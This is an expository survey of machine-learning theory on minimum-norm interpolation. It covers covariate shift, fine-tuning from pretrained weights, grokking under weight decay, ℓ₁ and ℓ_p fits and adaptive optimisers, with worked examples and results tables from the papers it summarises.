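For example, suppose 200 noiseless examples have one direction with variance 1, which carries all the signal, and 2 million directions with variance 0.001. The small directions act as a ridge penalty of 2,000, so the fit keeps only 200/2,200 = 1/11 of the true weight. Its error is about 83% of the squared signal. Multiplying the fit by 11 reduces the error to about 2%. Freeman's approximation gives a factor of 10 instead of 11. The overfitting is not benign, because r₀ is about ten times n, but the fit still has nearly the right direction.

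The best factor depends on the unknown true weights, so Freeman estimates it from held-out examples by regressing their targets, without an intercept, on the model's predictions. To prove this works, he replaces the minimum-norm fit with the sum of separate fits to small parts of the data.

Lengthening by a factor above 1 lowered the test error slightly more than the best negative ridge penalty did on one real data set with 2,000 features. It also helped on two gene-expression data sets, from leukaemia patients and breast tissue, though a negative penalty was at least as good on one of them. It didn't help on another data set, from earlier work on negative penalties, where ordinary positive ridge regression was better.

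The best factor also depends on the test inputs. In the earlier case of 200 noiseless examples with 1,000 equal-variance features, if every test input is a multiple of θ∗, the fit's predictions are about a fifth of the right answers, so multiplying them by 5 nearly removes the error. If every test input is at right angles to θ∗, the right answer is always zero and the best factor is 0. Freeman cites a related result by Patil and colleagues (2024), who found that a negative ridge penalty can be optimal for shifted test inputs even when the training features have equal variance.

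### Scaling each direction's error

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of the inputs, with the true weights unchanged. Mallinar, Zane and colleagues (2024), in *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift*, study its effect on minimum-norm fits to noisy targets. They assume that the training and test inputs have the same principal directions, with variances vᵢ in training and uᵢ in testing.

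The test inputs don't affect the fit, so the error δᵢ in each weight stays the same. The test error changes from the sum of vᵢδᵢ² to the sum of uᵢδᵢ², which multiplies each direction's contribution by uᵢ/vᵢ. A shift can therefore raise or lower the test error. Groups within a test population can have different test errors for the same reason.

Suppose the shift multiplies the variance of the k large directions by α and that of the small ones by β. Mallinar and colleagues concentrate on the error from noise, which dominates when overfitting is benign. It changes from about σ²(k/n + n/R_k) to about

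σ²(αk/n + βn/R_k).

The shift is beneficial, meaning that it reduces the error, if α and β are both at most 1 and at least one is below 1. It is harmful if both are at least 1 and at least one is above 1. If one is above 1 and the other below, the result depends on the number of small directions. The table shows this for 200 examples and 10 large directions, with errors as multiples of σ².

| Variance of the large directions | Variance of the small directions | Error with 1,000 small directions | Error with 10,000 small directions |
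| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| unchanged | unchanged | 0.250 | 0.070 |
| halved | halved | 0.125 | 0.035 |
| doubled | cut to a tenth | 0.120 | 0.102 |
| halved | doubled | 0.425 | 0.065 |

With 1,000 small directions, most of the error is in those directions, so a change in their variance determines whether the test error rises or falls. The large directions matter more when there are 10,000 small ones, because the noise is spread so thinly across them. Mallinar and colleagues call the first regime mild overparameterisation and the second severe. The boundary is where n/R_k equals |α − 1|/|1 − β| times k/n, so it depends on the shift as well as the training data. When the large variances double and the small ones fall to a tenth, the boundary is at about 3,600 small directions.

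In a simulation with this shift, 60 training examples and 10 large directions, Mallinar and colleagues found the predicted reversal. The shift reduced the error when there were moderately more than 60 features and raised it when there were many more.

The total variance of the test inputs therefore doesn't reliably predict the error. Earlier work, which let n and d grow in proportion, had linked higher total variance to higher error. Mallinar and colleagues gave a counterexample with 500 training examples, 70 directions of variance 1 and 4,830 of variance 0.005. Multiplying the large variances by 1.125 and the small ones by 0.65 raises the total variance by about 0.3%, yet the error fell in their simulation. Factors of 0.875 and 1.35 lower the total by about 0.3%, and the error rose. The formula predicts that the error changes by about 8% in each case.

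Adding more small directions lowers n/R_k, which protects the fit against an increase in their variance but not against an increase in the large variances, which contribute αk/n however many small directions there are. These results also assume that the small directions hold little signal. The fit already loses any signal there, and the shift also multiplies that error by β.

### Blurred and noisy images

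Mallinar and colleagues tested these predictions on CIFAR-10 photographs of dogs and trucks. They trained minimum-norm linear models on 500, 1,000 or 2,000 images, each with 3,072 pixel values, and tested the models on images with added blur or random noise. Blur lowers the variance by removing fine detail, while random noise raises it, mainly in the directions where it was small.

As the theory predicted, the models made fewer mistakes on blurred images than on the originals and more on noisy ones. The next table gives the excess classification error at a medium level of each corruption, for models trained on correct labels.

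| Training images | Blurred test images | Noisy test images | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 0.252 | 0.313 | 0.061 |
| 2,000 | 0.303 | 0.467 | 0.164 |

Training on 500 images instead of 2,000 gave lower error on both kinds of test image, and the type of corruption mattered less. This is another effect of the peak in double descent. With 2,000 images there are about 1.5 pixel values per example, which is fairly close to the peak, but with 500 there are about six. The smaller training set helps only in fits with no penalty, since a well-chosen ridge penalty would remove the peak.

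Applying blur and noise together lowered the large variances and raised the small ones. These images were easier than the originals when the model was severely overparameterised and harder when it was mildly overparameterised, as in the last row of the earlier table. (The main text calls 500 training images the mild case and 2,000 the severe one, but these labels should be swapped under the paper's own definition, and an appendix also treats fewer images as more overparameterised.) Adding noise only to the 200 highest-variance directions of blurred images had the opposite effect, again as predicted.

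These experiments violate several assumptions of the theory. The original and altered images don't have exactly the same principal directions, and no linear function determines whether a photograph shows a dog. The theory's predictions still agree with the experimental results, which suggests that they don't depend heavily on those assumptions, at least for this pair of classes.

### Input dimension in neural networks

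Mallinar and colleagues also trained neural networks with three hidden layers on 200 synthetic examples, until the networks fitted the noisy targets almost perfectly. With 2,000 input features, the error fell under shifts that should help and rose under shifts that should harm, as in the linear model. With 20 input features, both kinds of shift raised the error, although the supposedly beneficial ones raised it less. Widening the hidden layers from 512 to 2,048 units did not change this pattern.

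The same thing happened with ResNet-18 trained on the full CIFAR-10 training set. The network has about 11.7 million weights, far more than the 50,000 training images, but each image has only 3,072 pixel values. Blur and noise both raised its error, and noise raised it more.

A linear model with more weights than examples always has input directions that the training data never show, but a neural network with more weights than examples may not. In these experiments, the linear predictions held only when there were more input dimensions than examples. Many practical networks have more training examples than input dimensions, and Mallinar and colleagues cite evidence that overfitting is often not benign for them.

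Bartlett and colleagues are cautious about deep networks too. Very wide networks can behave like linear models with a huge number of features, whose variances may have the long tail that benign overfitting requires. But the theorem doesn't apply directly to these features because they are not combinations of independent variables.

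## Starting weights that training leaves unchanged

In the linear examples so far, gradient descent started from zero. Neural networks normally start from random weights, or from weights that somebody has already trained on another task. Let w₀ be the starting weights of a linear model. Every update adds a combination of training inputs, so training replaces the seen part of w₀ with the seen part of the true weights and leaves the unseen part alone. Without noise, it ends at

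θ̂ = Πθ∗ + (I − Π)w₀.

For example, suppose a model starts with weights [0,5] and trains on the input [1,0] with target 2. With a step size of 0.5, the weights go to [1,5], [1.5,5] and [1.75,5], and they approach [2,5]. For the input [0,1], the trained model predicts 5, as it did before training.

Of all the perfect fits, this one is closest to w₀, so the minimum-norm fit is the special case w₀ = 0. The test error becomes

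(θ∗ − w₀)ᵀ(I − Π)Σ(I − Π)(θ∗ − w₀).

If the true weights are [2,2], starting from [0,a] gives a lower error than starting from zero exactly when 0 < a < 4. Adding the spurious feature s = z₁ + αz₂ helped for the same range of α, because that model's effective weights are [2,α]. But the second effective weight in that model depends on the target. If the target were 4 instead of 2, that weight would be 2α, while training from [0,a] would still leave the second weight at a.

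*A Theoretical Analysis of Fine-tuning with Linear Teachers* (Shachaf, Brutzkus and Globerson, 2021) credits these formulas to earlier work and applies them to fine-tuning, where w₀ comes from training on another task. Fine-tuning beats starting from zero if the two tasks are similar enough in the directions that the new examples miss. The overall distance between the two tasks' weights predicts the result less well. In a test on pairs of handwritten-digit tasks with 15 training examples, that distance explained 68% of the variation in accuracy, while a bound that also uses the covariance of the inputs explained 89%.

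### A prior centred on the start

Gradient descent from w₀ finds the smallest change to the starting weights that makes them fit the training data. The matching prior is therefore the earlier Gaussian, with variance τ² for each weight, centred at w₀ instead of zero. The posterior mean is w₀ + Π(θ∗ − w₀), which is the formula for θ̂, and the posterior variance is the same as before.

If the entries of the starting weights w₀ are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance τ², the trained weights follow a Gaussian distribution with mean Πθ∗ and covariance τ²(I − Π), which is the posterior for the prior centred on zero. A linear model trained from a random start is therefore one draw from that posterior, and the minimum-norm fit is the posterior's mean. Under this prior, a single draw has twice the expected squared error of the minimum-norm fit, because the unseen part of the start adds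 as much error as the unseen part of the true weights.

Random starting weights can also be useful, because training several models from different starts shows which predictions the data don't determine. After training on [1,1] with target 2, the models all predict 2 for [1,1], but their predictions for [1,−1] have variance 2τ².

### Weight decay and delayed generalisation

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, which for gradient descent is the same as adding a ridge penalty. With the objective ½‖Zθ − Y‖² + ½λ‖θ‖² and step size η, the unseen part of the weights after t steps is

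(1 − ηλ)ᵗ(I − Π)w₀.

Along a seen direction where ZᵀZ has eigenvalue e, each step multiplies the distance from the ridge solution by 1 − η(e + λ). If λ is much smaller than e, the model fits the training data long before the starting weights decay along unseen directions.

The table follows the example from starting weights [0,5], with η = 0.5 and λ = 0.001. The last two columns give the squared error at the input [0,1] for two possible true values of the second weight.

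| Steps | Second weight | Training error | Test error if the true value is 0 | Test error if the true value is 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5.00 | 4 | 25 | 9 |
| 10 | 4.98 | 0.00002 | 24.8 | 8.9 |
| 1,000 | 3.03 | 0.000004 | 9.2 | 1.1 |
| 2,000 | 1.84 | 0.000004 | 3.4 | 0.03 |
| 5,000 | 0.41 | 0.000004 | 0.17 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 0.000004 | 0.001 | 3.9 |

Grokking is a fall in test error long after a model has fitted its training data. Here it happens because the weight drifts closer to its true value. If that value is 2, the weight passes it on its way to zero, and the test error rises again.

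Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, prove that this delay occurs in ridge regression started from random weights, for any target that is linear in the features. The time needed to fit the training data hardly depends on λ when λ is small, but the time until the test error falls is proportional to 1/λ. The delay grows only logarithmically with the size of the starting weights. The proof requires more features than examples, a small λ, and enough examples for the final ridge solution to predict well.

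The main experiments use 100 examples, 1,000 Gaussian features and λ = 10⁻⁴. With these settings, the bounds imply that the training error falls below 0.01 within about 1,500 steps, while the test error takes at least about 12,000 steps to fall that low. The observed times changed with λ and the other settings much as the bounds predict. Small ReLU networks trained to learn the zero function showed a similar pattern.

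In the linear experiment, however, the model learns little about the target. The inputs have squared length of about 1, spread over 1,000 features, and the true weights have length 1, so a model that always predicts zero has a test error of only 0.001. The model with random starting weights has a test error of about 1. Nearly all of the late improvement therefore comes from removing the effect of those starting weights. The theorem also covers targets for which zero is a bad prediction, but it requires more examples for them.

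Xu and colleagues describe grokking in their setting as a move from a misspecified prior to a well-specified one. In the formulas above, the prior's centre moves from w₀ to zero. This helps only if zero is closer than w₀ to the true weights in the unseen directions.

### Late gains that come from the norm

*Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation* (Kur, Rugina and colleagues, 2026) studies a source of late improvement that does not involve starting weights left unchanged by training. Its theorems compare fits with different penalties, not fits at different times in training. Each fit minimises ‖Y − Zθ‖ plus a multiple of some norm of θ. Because the first term is not squared, a small enough penalty, even one above zero, makes the fit exactly the minimum-norm interpolator.

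The main quantity, S, is the change in test error per unit change in training error, just before the fit becomes exact. If S is positive, the last bit of fitting lowers the test error.

For the Euclidean norm, S is zero without noise and negative with noise. The example with training input [1,0] and target 2 shows the noiseless result. A ridge penalty lowers the first weight from 2 to 2/(1 + λ), so the misfit is about 2λ, but the test error changes only by a multiple of the misfit squared. Kur and colleagues conclude that the delay in Xu and colleagues' work comes from the slow decay of the starting weights, not from the Euclidean norm itself.

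Other norms can produce a late gain. The ℓᵣ norm raises the absolute weights to the power r, adds them up and takes the rth root. It is the Euclidean norm at r = 2, and values closer to 1 favour solutions with few large weights. Kur and colleagues prove the following for Gaussian inputs:

- For r strictly between 1 and 2, S is positive if the target uses few enough features and there are many more features than examples. It grows as r falls and as the target becomes sparser. Both results hold with or without noise.
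- At r = 1, S can be infinite without noise, but only at the critical number of examples for recovering the target and if few of its nonzero weights are close to zero. With noise, S is negative.
- If the true weights are Gaussian, with no sparsity at all, S is negative for every r from 1 up to but not including 2.

Their most extreme result uses a family of norms that mix the sum of the absolute weights with the largest absolute weight. A small change in the mixture moves the test error from zero to that of a model that always predicts zero, while the training error stays negligible. The result requires noiseless targets, far more features than examples, and true weights of ±1 on a particular number of features, roughly 109 for 1,000 examples and 100,000 features.

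Kur and colleagues trained diagonal linear networks, in which each effective weight is a difference between two products of trained numbers. With 2,000 examples and 10,000 features, the late gain was larger for sparser targets and for smaller starting weights, which make the network favour sparse solutions. A transformer trained on modular arithmetic also had a larger late gain when its output scale was smaller. These results match the ordering the theory predicts, but the theorems do not predict how many steps a late gain takes. So far, only numerical results support the link between stopping a network early and using a larger penalty.

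### Sensitivity to changes off the data

Starting weights that training leaves unchanged can make a model sensitive to small changes in its input. In the first example, the trained weights [2,5] predict 2 for the training input [1,0], but 0 for [1,−0.4]. If the weights had started at [0,0.5], the second coordinate of the input would have to change by 4 to bring the prediction to 0.

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, prove a version of this for classifiers. Their network has m hidden units and takes d-dimensional inputs, and the training inputs all lie in a subspace of dimension d − ℓ. The first-layer weights start as Gaussian with variance 1/d, and the output weights stay fixed at ±1/√m during training.

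Each hidden unit's update is a combination of training inputs, as in a linear model, so its weights off the subspace stay at their random starting values. If k units are active for an input in the subspace, the output's gradient in the missing directions has length at least

√(kℓ/(2md)),

with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16). With half of the units active and half of the dimensions missing, this is about 0.35, however many training examples there are.

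A large gradient does not guarantee that a small change will flip the answer, because moving the input also switches units on and off. A second theorem handles this. It shows that a single direction off the subspace can flip the label of any given input in the subspace with high probability. The required distance is at most

8√2 · |N(x)| · (m/k′) · √(d/ℓ),

where N(x) is the network's output and k′ counts the active units that push against the current label. With half of the dimensions missing and a quarter of the units counted in k′, the bound is 64|N(x)|. A typical input has length √d in the case they consider, so the change is relatively small only when d is very large.

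The second theorem also requires ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1)ln(m²d), so a network with 100 hidden units and 100,000 input dimensions would need about 66,000 missing dimensions. Melamed and colleagues call this kind of requirement a technical limitation of the proof, and their experiments use much smaller inputs.

If the starting weights have standard deviation β, the gradient off the subspace is at most β√(2kℓ/m), so smaller starting weights lower this bound in proportion. An L2 penalty multiplies the leftover weights by (1 − ηλ) at each step, as in ridge regression.

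Melamed and colleagues tested a three-layer network on points from a 28-dimensional sphere within 784 dimensions, and on handwritten digits projected onto a 32-dimensional subspace. For 200 random points, they measured how far an attack had to move the input to change the label. Shrinking the first layer's starting weights increased this distance for moves off the data's subspace but hardly changed it for moves within it. On two small data sets that they could plot, both smaller starting weights and an L2 penalty moved the decision boundary away from the data in the missing directions.

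Ordinary images do not lie exactly in a small subspace. In CIFAR-10, 98 directions account for 90% of the variance, but the images still vary a little along the others. Training also changes the weights along these other directions, but slowly, so the theorem describes a limit that real data approach.

### Fine-tuning a pretrained model

A pretrained start is usually much better than a random one, so keeping its unseen part should help. In a network with more than one layer, however, training can change the predictions in unseen directions. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, explain how. (This is a different Kumar from the one who studied probes with Tan and Sharma.)

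Their linear network predicts vᵀBx, where the matrix B computes features from the input x, and v is the last layer. Pretraining supplies B, while v starts at zero or at random values. Each row of the gradient for B is a combination of training inputs, so fine-tuning leaves the features Bu unchanged for any unseen direction u. But it changes the features of inputs like the training data, and v adapts to those new features. The prediction in the unseen direction, vᵀBu, therefore changes with v.

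Suppose the only feature is B = [1,1], the true weights are [2,2], and the training input is again [1,0] with target 2. The pretrained feature is perfect, so setting v = 2 recovers the true weights. When both layers train with very small steps, b₁² − v² stays constant, where b₁ is the first entry of B, and this determines where fine-tuning ends.

| Method | Final v | Final B | Effective weights | Squared error at [0,1] |
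| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Train only the last layer | 2 | [1,1] | [2,2] | 0 |
| Train everything, from v = 0 | 1.25 | [1.60,1] | [2,1.25] | 0.56 |
| Train everything, from v = 3 | 2.91 | [0.69,1] | [2,2.91] | 0.83 |
| Train the last layer first, then everything | 2 | [1,1] | [2,2] | 0 |

All four fit the training example. In the second row, v stops growing at 1.25 because b₁ has also grown, while the second entry of B has not. In the fourth row, the error is already zero when the second stage begins, so no weights change during that stage.

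When the pretrained feature is bad, fine-tuning can do better than training only the last layer. If B starts as [1,2], training only the last layer gives [2,4], with a squared error of 4, while training everything from v = 0 gives about [2,2.5], with a squared error of 0.25.

Kumar and colleagues prove that fine-tuning from a random last layer leaves some error outside the training span throughout training, even with perfect features, so stopping early cannot remove it. Starting from the trained last layer gives zero error, but they prove this only for perfect features, where training the last layer alone also gives zero error.

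They tested image models on ten distribution shifts, such as training on sketches and testing on photographs. The table gives accuracy in percent, first on new data similar to the fine-tuning data and then on the shifted data.

| Method | Same distribution, average | Changed distribution, average | Sketches to other styles | CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Train everything | 85.1 | 59.3 | 55.5 | 92.3 |
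| Train only the last layer | 82.9 | 66.2 | 79.7 | 82.7 |
| Last layer first, then everything | 85.7 | 68.9 | 80.7 | 93.5 |

Full fine-tuning beats training only the last layer by a wide margin on CIFAR-10.1, because that dataset closely imitates CIFAR-10. Across all ten datasets, however, full fine-tuning scored 61.3%, against 67.1% for training only the last layer, even when the stopping point and learning rate were chosen on the changed data itself.

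The evidence for the mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the remedy. On one data set, Kumar and colleagues measured how far fine-tuning moved each image's features. The average distance was 0.0188 for images like the training data and 0.0167 for the others. The first distance was larger, as predicted, but in the linear theory, features in unseen directions would not move at all. Training the last layer first reduced both distances to about 0.001.

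### Pretrained models in 2025 and 2026

According to *Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025), plain fine-tuning still improves accuracy on data like the training data but significantly lowers it on other data, including on tasks that the model could do without fine-tuning. Researchers also still use the remedy of starting from a trained last layer, as *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) does for some of its models.

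Results on how far features move are less consistent. *Multi-Task Fine-Tuning Enables Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Atomistic Models* (2026) measured the distance between a model's representations before and after fine-tuning. The distance was 3.75 for test data like the training data and 6.54 for test data unlike it, the reverse of the pattern Kumar and colleagues found. Fine-tuning on several tasks at once reduced these distances to 1.49 and 1.97. The two papers use different measures, but the linear account doesn't describe every pretrained model.

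Training the last layer first may also only postpone the distortion of the pretrained features. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) considers a new task that needs one feature the pretrained model lacks. When the last layer is trained alone, it partly compensates for the missing feature by putting the wrong weights on the old ones. Training the whole network then has to undo this, which changes the old features. In an experiment with 20 old features, 500 inputs and 4,000 examples, the old features ended up about as distorted as they do under ordinary fine-tuning.

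Two other methods kept the old features nearly intact. One trains the last layer much faster than the first. The other penalises the first layer's distance from its pretrained weights, which amounts to adding the prior centred on w₀ to the objective. Boursier and Flammarion warn that this penalty can be harmful when the old features need small changes.

Pretraining can also affect how easily each weight changes. In *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) study diagonal linear networks and reset the effective weights to zero before fine-tuning. The pretrained first layer still lowers the penalty for putting weight on features that mattered in pretraining. When weights are small, the penalty on a weight z is z²/(2q), where q grows with the size of the pretrained weight on the same feature. In terms of priors, pretraining here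 changes the variances and leaves the centre at zero. They also found that the scale of the weights at the start of pretraining affected fine-tuning results in image networks and small transformers.

A problem similar to Kumar and colleagues' arises in robotics, where many controllers attach a new network, called an action expert, to a pretrained vision-language model. The November 2026 survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* notes that an untrained action expert can damage the pretrained model's knowledge and slow training. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) proposed blocking the action expert's gradients from reaching the pretrained weights, while separately training those weights to predict actions.

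In *Wiring Matters* (2026), blocking the gradients from another kind of added output network raised average success from 85.5% to 96.2%. Without the block, the controller scored 7.6 points lower than with no added network. It still succeeded every time on tasks that only required recognising and reaching an object, and got worse mainly on tasks that required understanding the instruction.

It is less clear how much the block helps in general. *Should the Action Expert Train the VLM?* (2026) points out that researchers rarely test it separately from other safeguards. Fine-tuning all the weights on a narrow set of robot data can also degrade a pretrained model, regardless of which gradients reach it.

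## Other norms and other optimisers

The smallest perfect fit depends on how we measure the weights. Euclidean length squares every weight and counts them all equally. If we penalise some weights more than others, or penalise something other than their squares, the same training data can lead to a different fit. The choice of optimiser can also change the fit, even when nobody has chosen a norm.

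### Waves that agree at every sample

Muthukumar, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2019), in *Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression*, explain the first effect with an idea from signal processing. Suppose we measure a signal at n evenly spaced points, x = 0, 1/n, 2/n and so on, and the features are complex waves e^(2πikx), each combining a cosine and a sine, with frequencies k = 0, 1, 2, … At the point x = j/n, adding n to the frequency multiplies the wave by e^(2πij), which is 1. The waves with frequencies k, k + n, k + 2n and so on, which engineers call aliases, therefore have the same value at every training point, although they differ in between.

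With 100 points and 1,000 frequencies, the waves fall into groups of ten aliases. Suppose the true signal is the constant 1, which is the wave of frequency 0 with weight 1. The ten weights in its group need only add up to 1 to fit the data, so the minimum-norm fit makes each of them 0.1.

Over the whole interval, the waves are orthogonal and have mean square 1, so the test error is the sum of the squared errors in the weights. The lost signal contributes 0.9² = 0.81. The nine aliases, which add a false signal between the training points, contribute 9 × 0.1² = 0.09. The total is 0.90, which matches the 1 − n/d error for randomly drawn features.

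If the weight θ_k on wave k has prior variance v_k, the best guess is the perfect fit with the smallest sum of θ_k²/v_k. At the minimum, θ_k/v_k is the same for every wave in a group, so each wave's share of the signal is v_k divided by the group's total variance. If frequency 0 has 91 times the variance of each alias, it keeps 91% of the signal and each alias gets 1%.

| Variance of frequency 0 relative to each alias | True wave | Error from lost signal | Error from false signal | Total |
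| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | frequency 0 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| 91 | frequency 0 | 0.0081 | 0.0009 | 0.009 |
| 91 | frequency 100 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 1.81 |

The last row has the same training data as the second, but the preference for low frequencies is now wrong. The error is 1.81, while predicting zero everywhere would give 1.

The opposite preference reduces the error from noise in the targets. With equal variances, the fit spreads each group's share of the noise over ten waves, which cuts the total to 0.1σ². If the lowest frequency in every group has the 91-fold variance, the fit keeps the same fraction of the noise as of the signal, and the error is 0.83σ². Favouring only the ten lowest frequencies overall, the pattern of variances that makes overfitting benign, gives 0.17σ².

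### The sum of absolute weights

The ℓ₁ norm adds up the absolute values of the weights instead of their squares. In the redundant-feature example, the training input is z = [1,0], with s = 1 and target 2, so a perfect fit needs θ₁ + w = 2. Every split with both weights nonnegative ties for the smallest ℓ₁ norm, which is 2. Since s = z₁ + αz₂, the effective weights are [2,αw], and the second can be anything between 0 and 2α.

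Even a small change of scale breaks the tie completely. If we double s, a weight of 1 on it fits the training data as well as a weight of 2 on z₁. The ℓ₁ fit then puts all the weight on s, and the effective weights are [2,2α]. If we halve s, the fit puts no weight on it.

| Scale of s | Second effective weight, ℓ₁ fit | Second effective weight, Euclidean fit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.4α |
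| 1 | anything from 0 to 2α | α |
| 2 | 2α | 1.6α |

If the true second weight is 2, doubling s makes the ℓ₁ fit exactly right at α = 1. At α = 2 the fit gives 4, which is as far from 2 as the core model's 0.

The matching prior is a Laplace distribution for each weight, which has a sharp peak at zero and heavier tails than a Gaussian. The ℓ₁ fit is the most probable set of weights under this prior, not the posterior mean. With a Laplace scale of 1, doubling s gives a posterior mean of about 0.71 for the weight on s, while the ℓ₁ fit gives 1. The sudden jump therefore comes from choosing the most probable weights, and the posterior mean under the same prior would change gradually.

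### When an ℓ₁ fit finds the true weights

People use ℓ₁ fits because they favour sparse solutions, which have few nonzero weights. For example, let the two training inputs be [1,0,0.8] and [0,1,0.6], with noiseless targets and Σ = I.

| True weights | ℓ₁ fit | Test error | Euclidean fit | Test error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| [0,0,1] | [0,0,1] | 0 | [0.4,0.3,0.5] | 0.50 |
| [1,1,0] | [0,0.25,1.25] | 3.13 | [0.44,0.58,0.7] | 0.98 |

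Here the ℓ₁ fit recovers any true weight vector with a single nonzero entry. When the true vector has two nonzero entries, using the third feature fits the same targets with a smaller ℓ₁ norm, and the ℓ₁ fit's error is greater than 2, the error from predicting zero.

A standard condition for recovery is the restricted isometry property, which requires a number δ well below 1 such that ‖Zθ‖²/n lies between (1 − δ)‖θ‖² and (1 + δ)‖θ‖² for every weight vector θ with at most k nonzero entries. No nonzero sparse vector can then lie entirely in the unseen directions. Two different sparse weight vectors therefore can't produce the same targets, and if δ is small enough, the ℓ₁ fit recovers the true one. Gaussian inputs usually satisfy the condition when n is large enough compared with the number of nonzero weights.

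Exact aliases violate this condition, because the difference between two of them has only two nonzero weights and is zero at every training point. An ℓ₁ fit to the evenly spaced samples therefore can't identify the right alias, since all ten have the same ℓ₁ norm. An exact copy of a feature causes the same problem, because sparsity doesn't favour either of two identical columns.

The other weakness of an ℓ₁ fit is its sensitivity to noise. It needs at most n nonzero weights, so it can't spread the noise thinly over thousands of features. According to *Minimum Norm Interpolation via The Local Theory of Banach Spaces*, its error for a sparse target and Gaussian inputs is about σ²/log(d/n) when d is much larger than n. With 200 examples, this is roughly 0.26σ² for 10,000 features and still 0.12σ² for a million.

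Any perfect fit to noisy data has some error, even one chosen by someone who knows the true weights. Muthukumar and colleagues calculate the lowest error possible. For independent Gaussian features, this minimum averages about 0.02σ² with 200 examples and 10,000 features. The noise term of the Euclidean fit has the same average, but the Euclidean fit also loses nearly all of the signal.

Muthukumar and colleagues therefore combine the two norms. They first estimate the sparse signal, then fit the remaining noise with the smallest Euclidean norm. Zhou and Ge (2023), in *Implicit Regularization Leads to Benign Overfitting for Sparse Linear Regression*, get a similar result from a single run of gradient descent. They write the weights as

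θ = v + λ(w² − u²),

where the squares apply entry by entry and λ is a fixed number. The gradients for w and u are proportional to w and u themselves, so from a tiny start the few entries that match the signal grow much faster than the rest. The ordinary weights v then absorb the noise. The resulting squared error is within logarithmic factors of σ²k/n for k nonzero true weights, the best rate any method can hope for. But the theorem behind this rate needs n to be at least about k⁴ and at most about √d, so 1,000 examples would call for a million features or more.

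### Norms between ℓ₁ and Euclidean

The ℓ_p norms with p between 1 and 2 offer a compromise without a second stage. A companion paper, also titled *Minimum Norm Interpolation via The Local Theory of Banach Spaces* (2026), proves sharp error bounds for them and extends earlier results for Gaussian inputs to many other distributions, including independent ±1 features.

The main assumption is that the norm is 2-uniformly convex. For some t > 0 and any two weight vectors a and b,

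‖(a + b)/2‖² + t‖(a − b)/2‖² ≤ (‖a‖² + ‖b‖²)/2.

The average of two different perfect fits of equal length is then strictly shorter than either, so two fits can't tie for shortest. Euclidean length has t = 1, and for ℓ_p norms t is of order p − 1. The ℓ₁ norm fails the condition. In the example with the redundant feature, for instance, the fits [2,0] and [0,2] for z₁ and s have ℓ₁ norm 2, and so does their average, [1,1].

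The paper also assumes that fitting pure noise takes a larger norm than fitting the true signal. Otherwise, minimising the norm would not favour the signal. For a target with a few nonzero weights, and ignoring logarithms, the assumption holds if d is between n and n^(q/2), where 1/p + 1/q = 1. With 1,000 examples and p = 1.5, the upper limit is about 32,000 features. This limit rises quickly as p approaches 1, and the range disappears at p = 2.

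For neural networks, a natural norm is a weighted sum of the absolute output weights. *Minimum-Norm Interpolation in Weighted Variation Spaces* (Li, Shi and Zhou, 2026) studies the fit with the smallest such norm by a ReLU network with one hidden layer, using noiseless data from inside a ball. Let h be the largest distance from any point in the ball to the nearest training input. The root-mean-square error is at most a constant times h^(3/4) times the norm of the true function. If no training input is too close to the boundary, some functions of norm 1 are zero at every training input but have an average size of order h^(3/4), so no other rule can improve on this rate in the worst case. Halving h lowers the bound by about 40%, but in ten dimensions this requires roughly 1,000 times as many inputs.

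### Optimisers that rescale each weight

Gradient descent from zero reaches the fit with the smallest Euclidean norm because every update is a combination of training inputs. Adaptive optimisers such as Adam, AdaGrad and RMSProp divide each weight's update by a running measure of the size of that weight's past gradients, so weights with small gradients move about as fast as weights with large ones. The rescaled updates are usually no longer combinations of training inputs, so they also change the weights in directions the data never show.

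For example, take the training input [1,3] with target 2. The gradients for the two weights are always in the ratio 1:3, so gradient descent ends at [0.2,0.6]. An adaptive optimiser cancels this ratio, so it moves both weights by the same amount and ends at [0.5,0.5]. [0.5,0.5] has the smallest ℓ∞ norm (the largest absolute weight) of all the perfect fits.

*The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues, 2017) proves where AdaGrad, RMSProp and Adam converge in a special case. The vector sign(ZᵀY) holds the sign of each feature's inner product with the targets. If some multiple of this vector fits the data perfectly, all three optimisers converge to that multiple when started from zero. This is because the gradient stays a multiple of ZᵀY throughout, and dividing each entry by its own size leaves only the signs. The paper does not derive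 a general formula for where adaptive optimisers converge.

They use the special case to construct a classification problem. The labels are 1 and −1. The first feature equals the label, and the second and third always equal 1. Each positive example also has one feature that is 1 for that example alone, and each negative example has five. Only the first feature helps classify new examples.

With two positive examples and one negative, the two kinds of fit are:

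| Feature | Weight, adaptive optimisers | Weight, gradient descent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The label | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Each constant feature | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| Each feature unique to a positive example | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| Each feature unique to the negative example | −1/4 | −1/6 |

Both fits give the training examples scores of exactly 1 and −1. A new example has none of the training examples' unique features, so its score comes from the first three weights. The adaptive fit gives 3/4 for a new positive example and 1/4 for a new negative one, so it classifies every new example as positive. Gradient descent gives 5/6 and −1/6, which have the correct signs.

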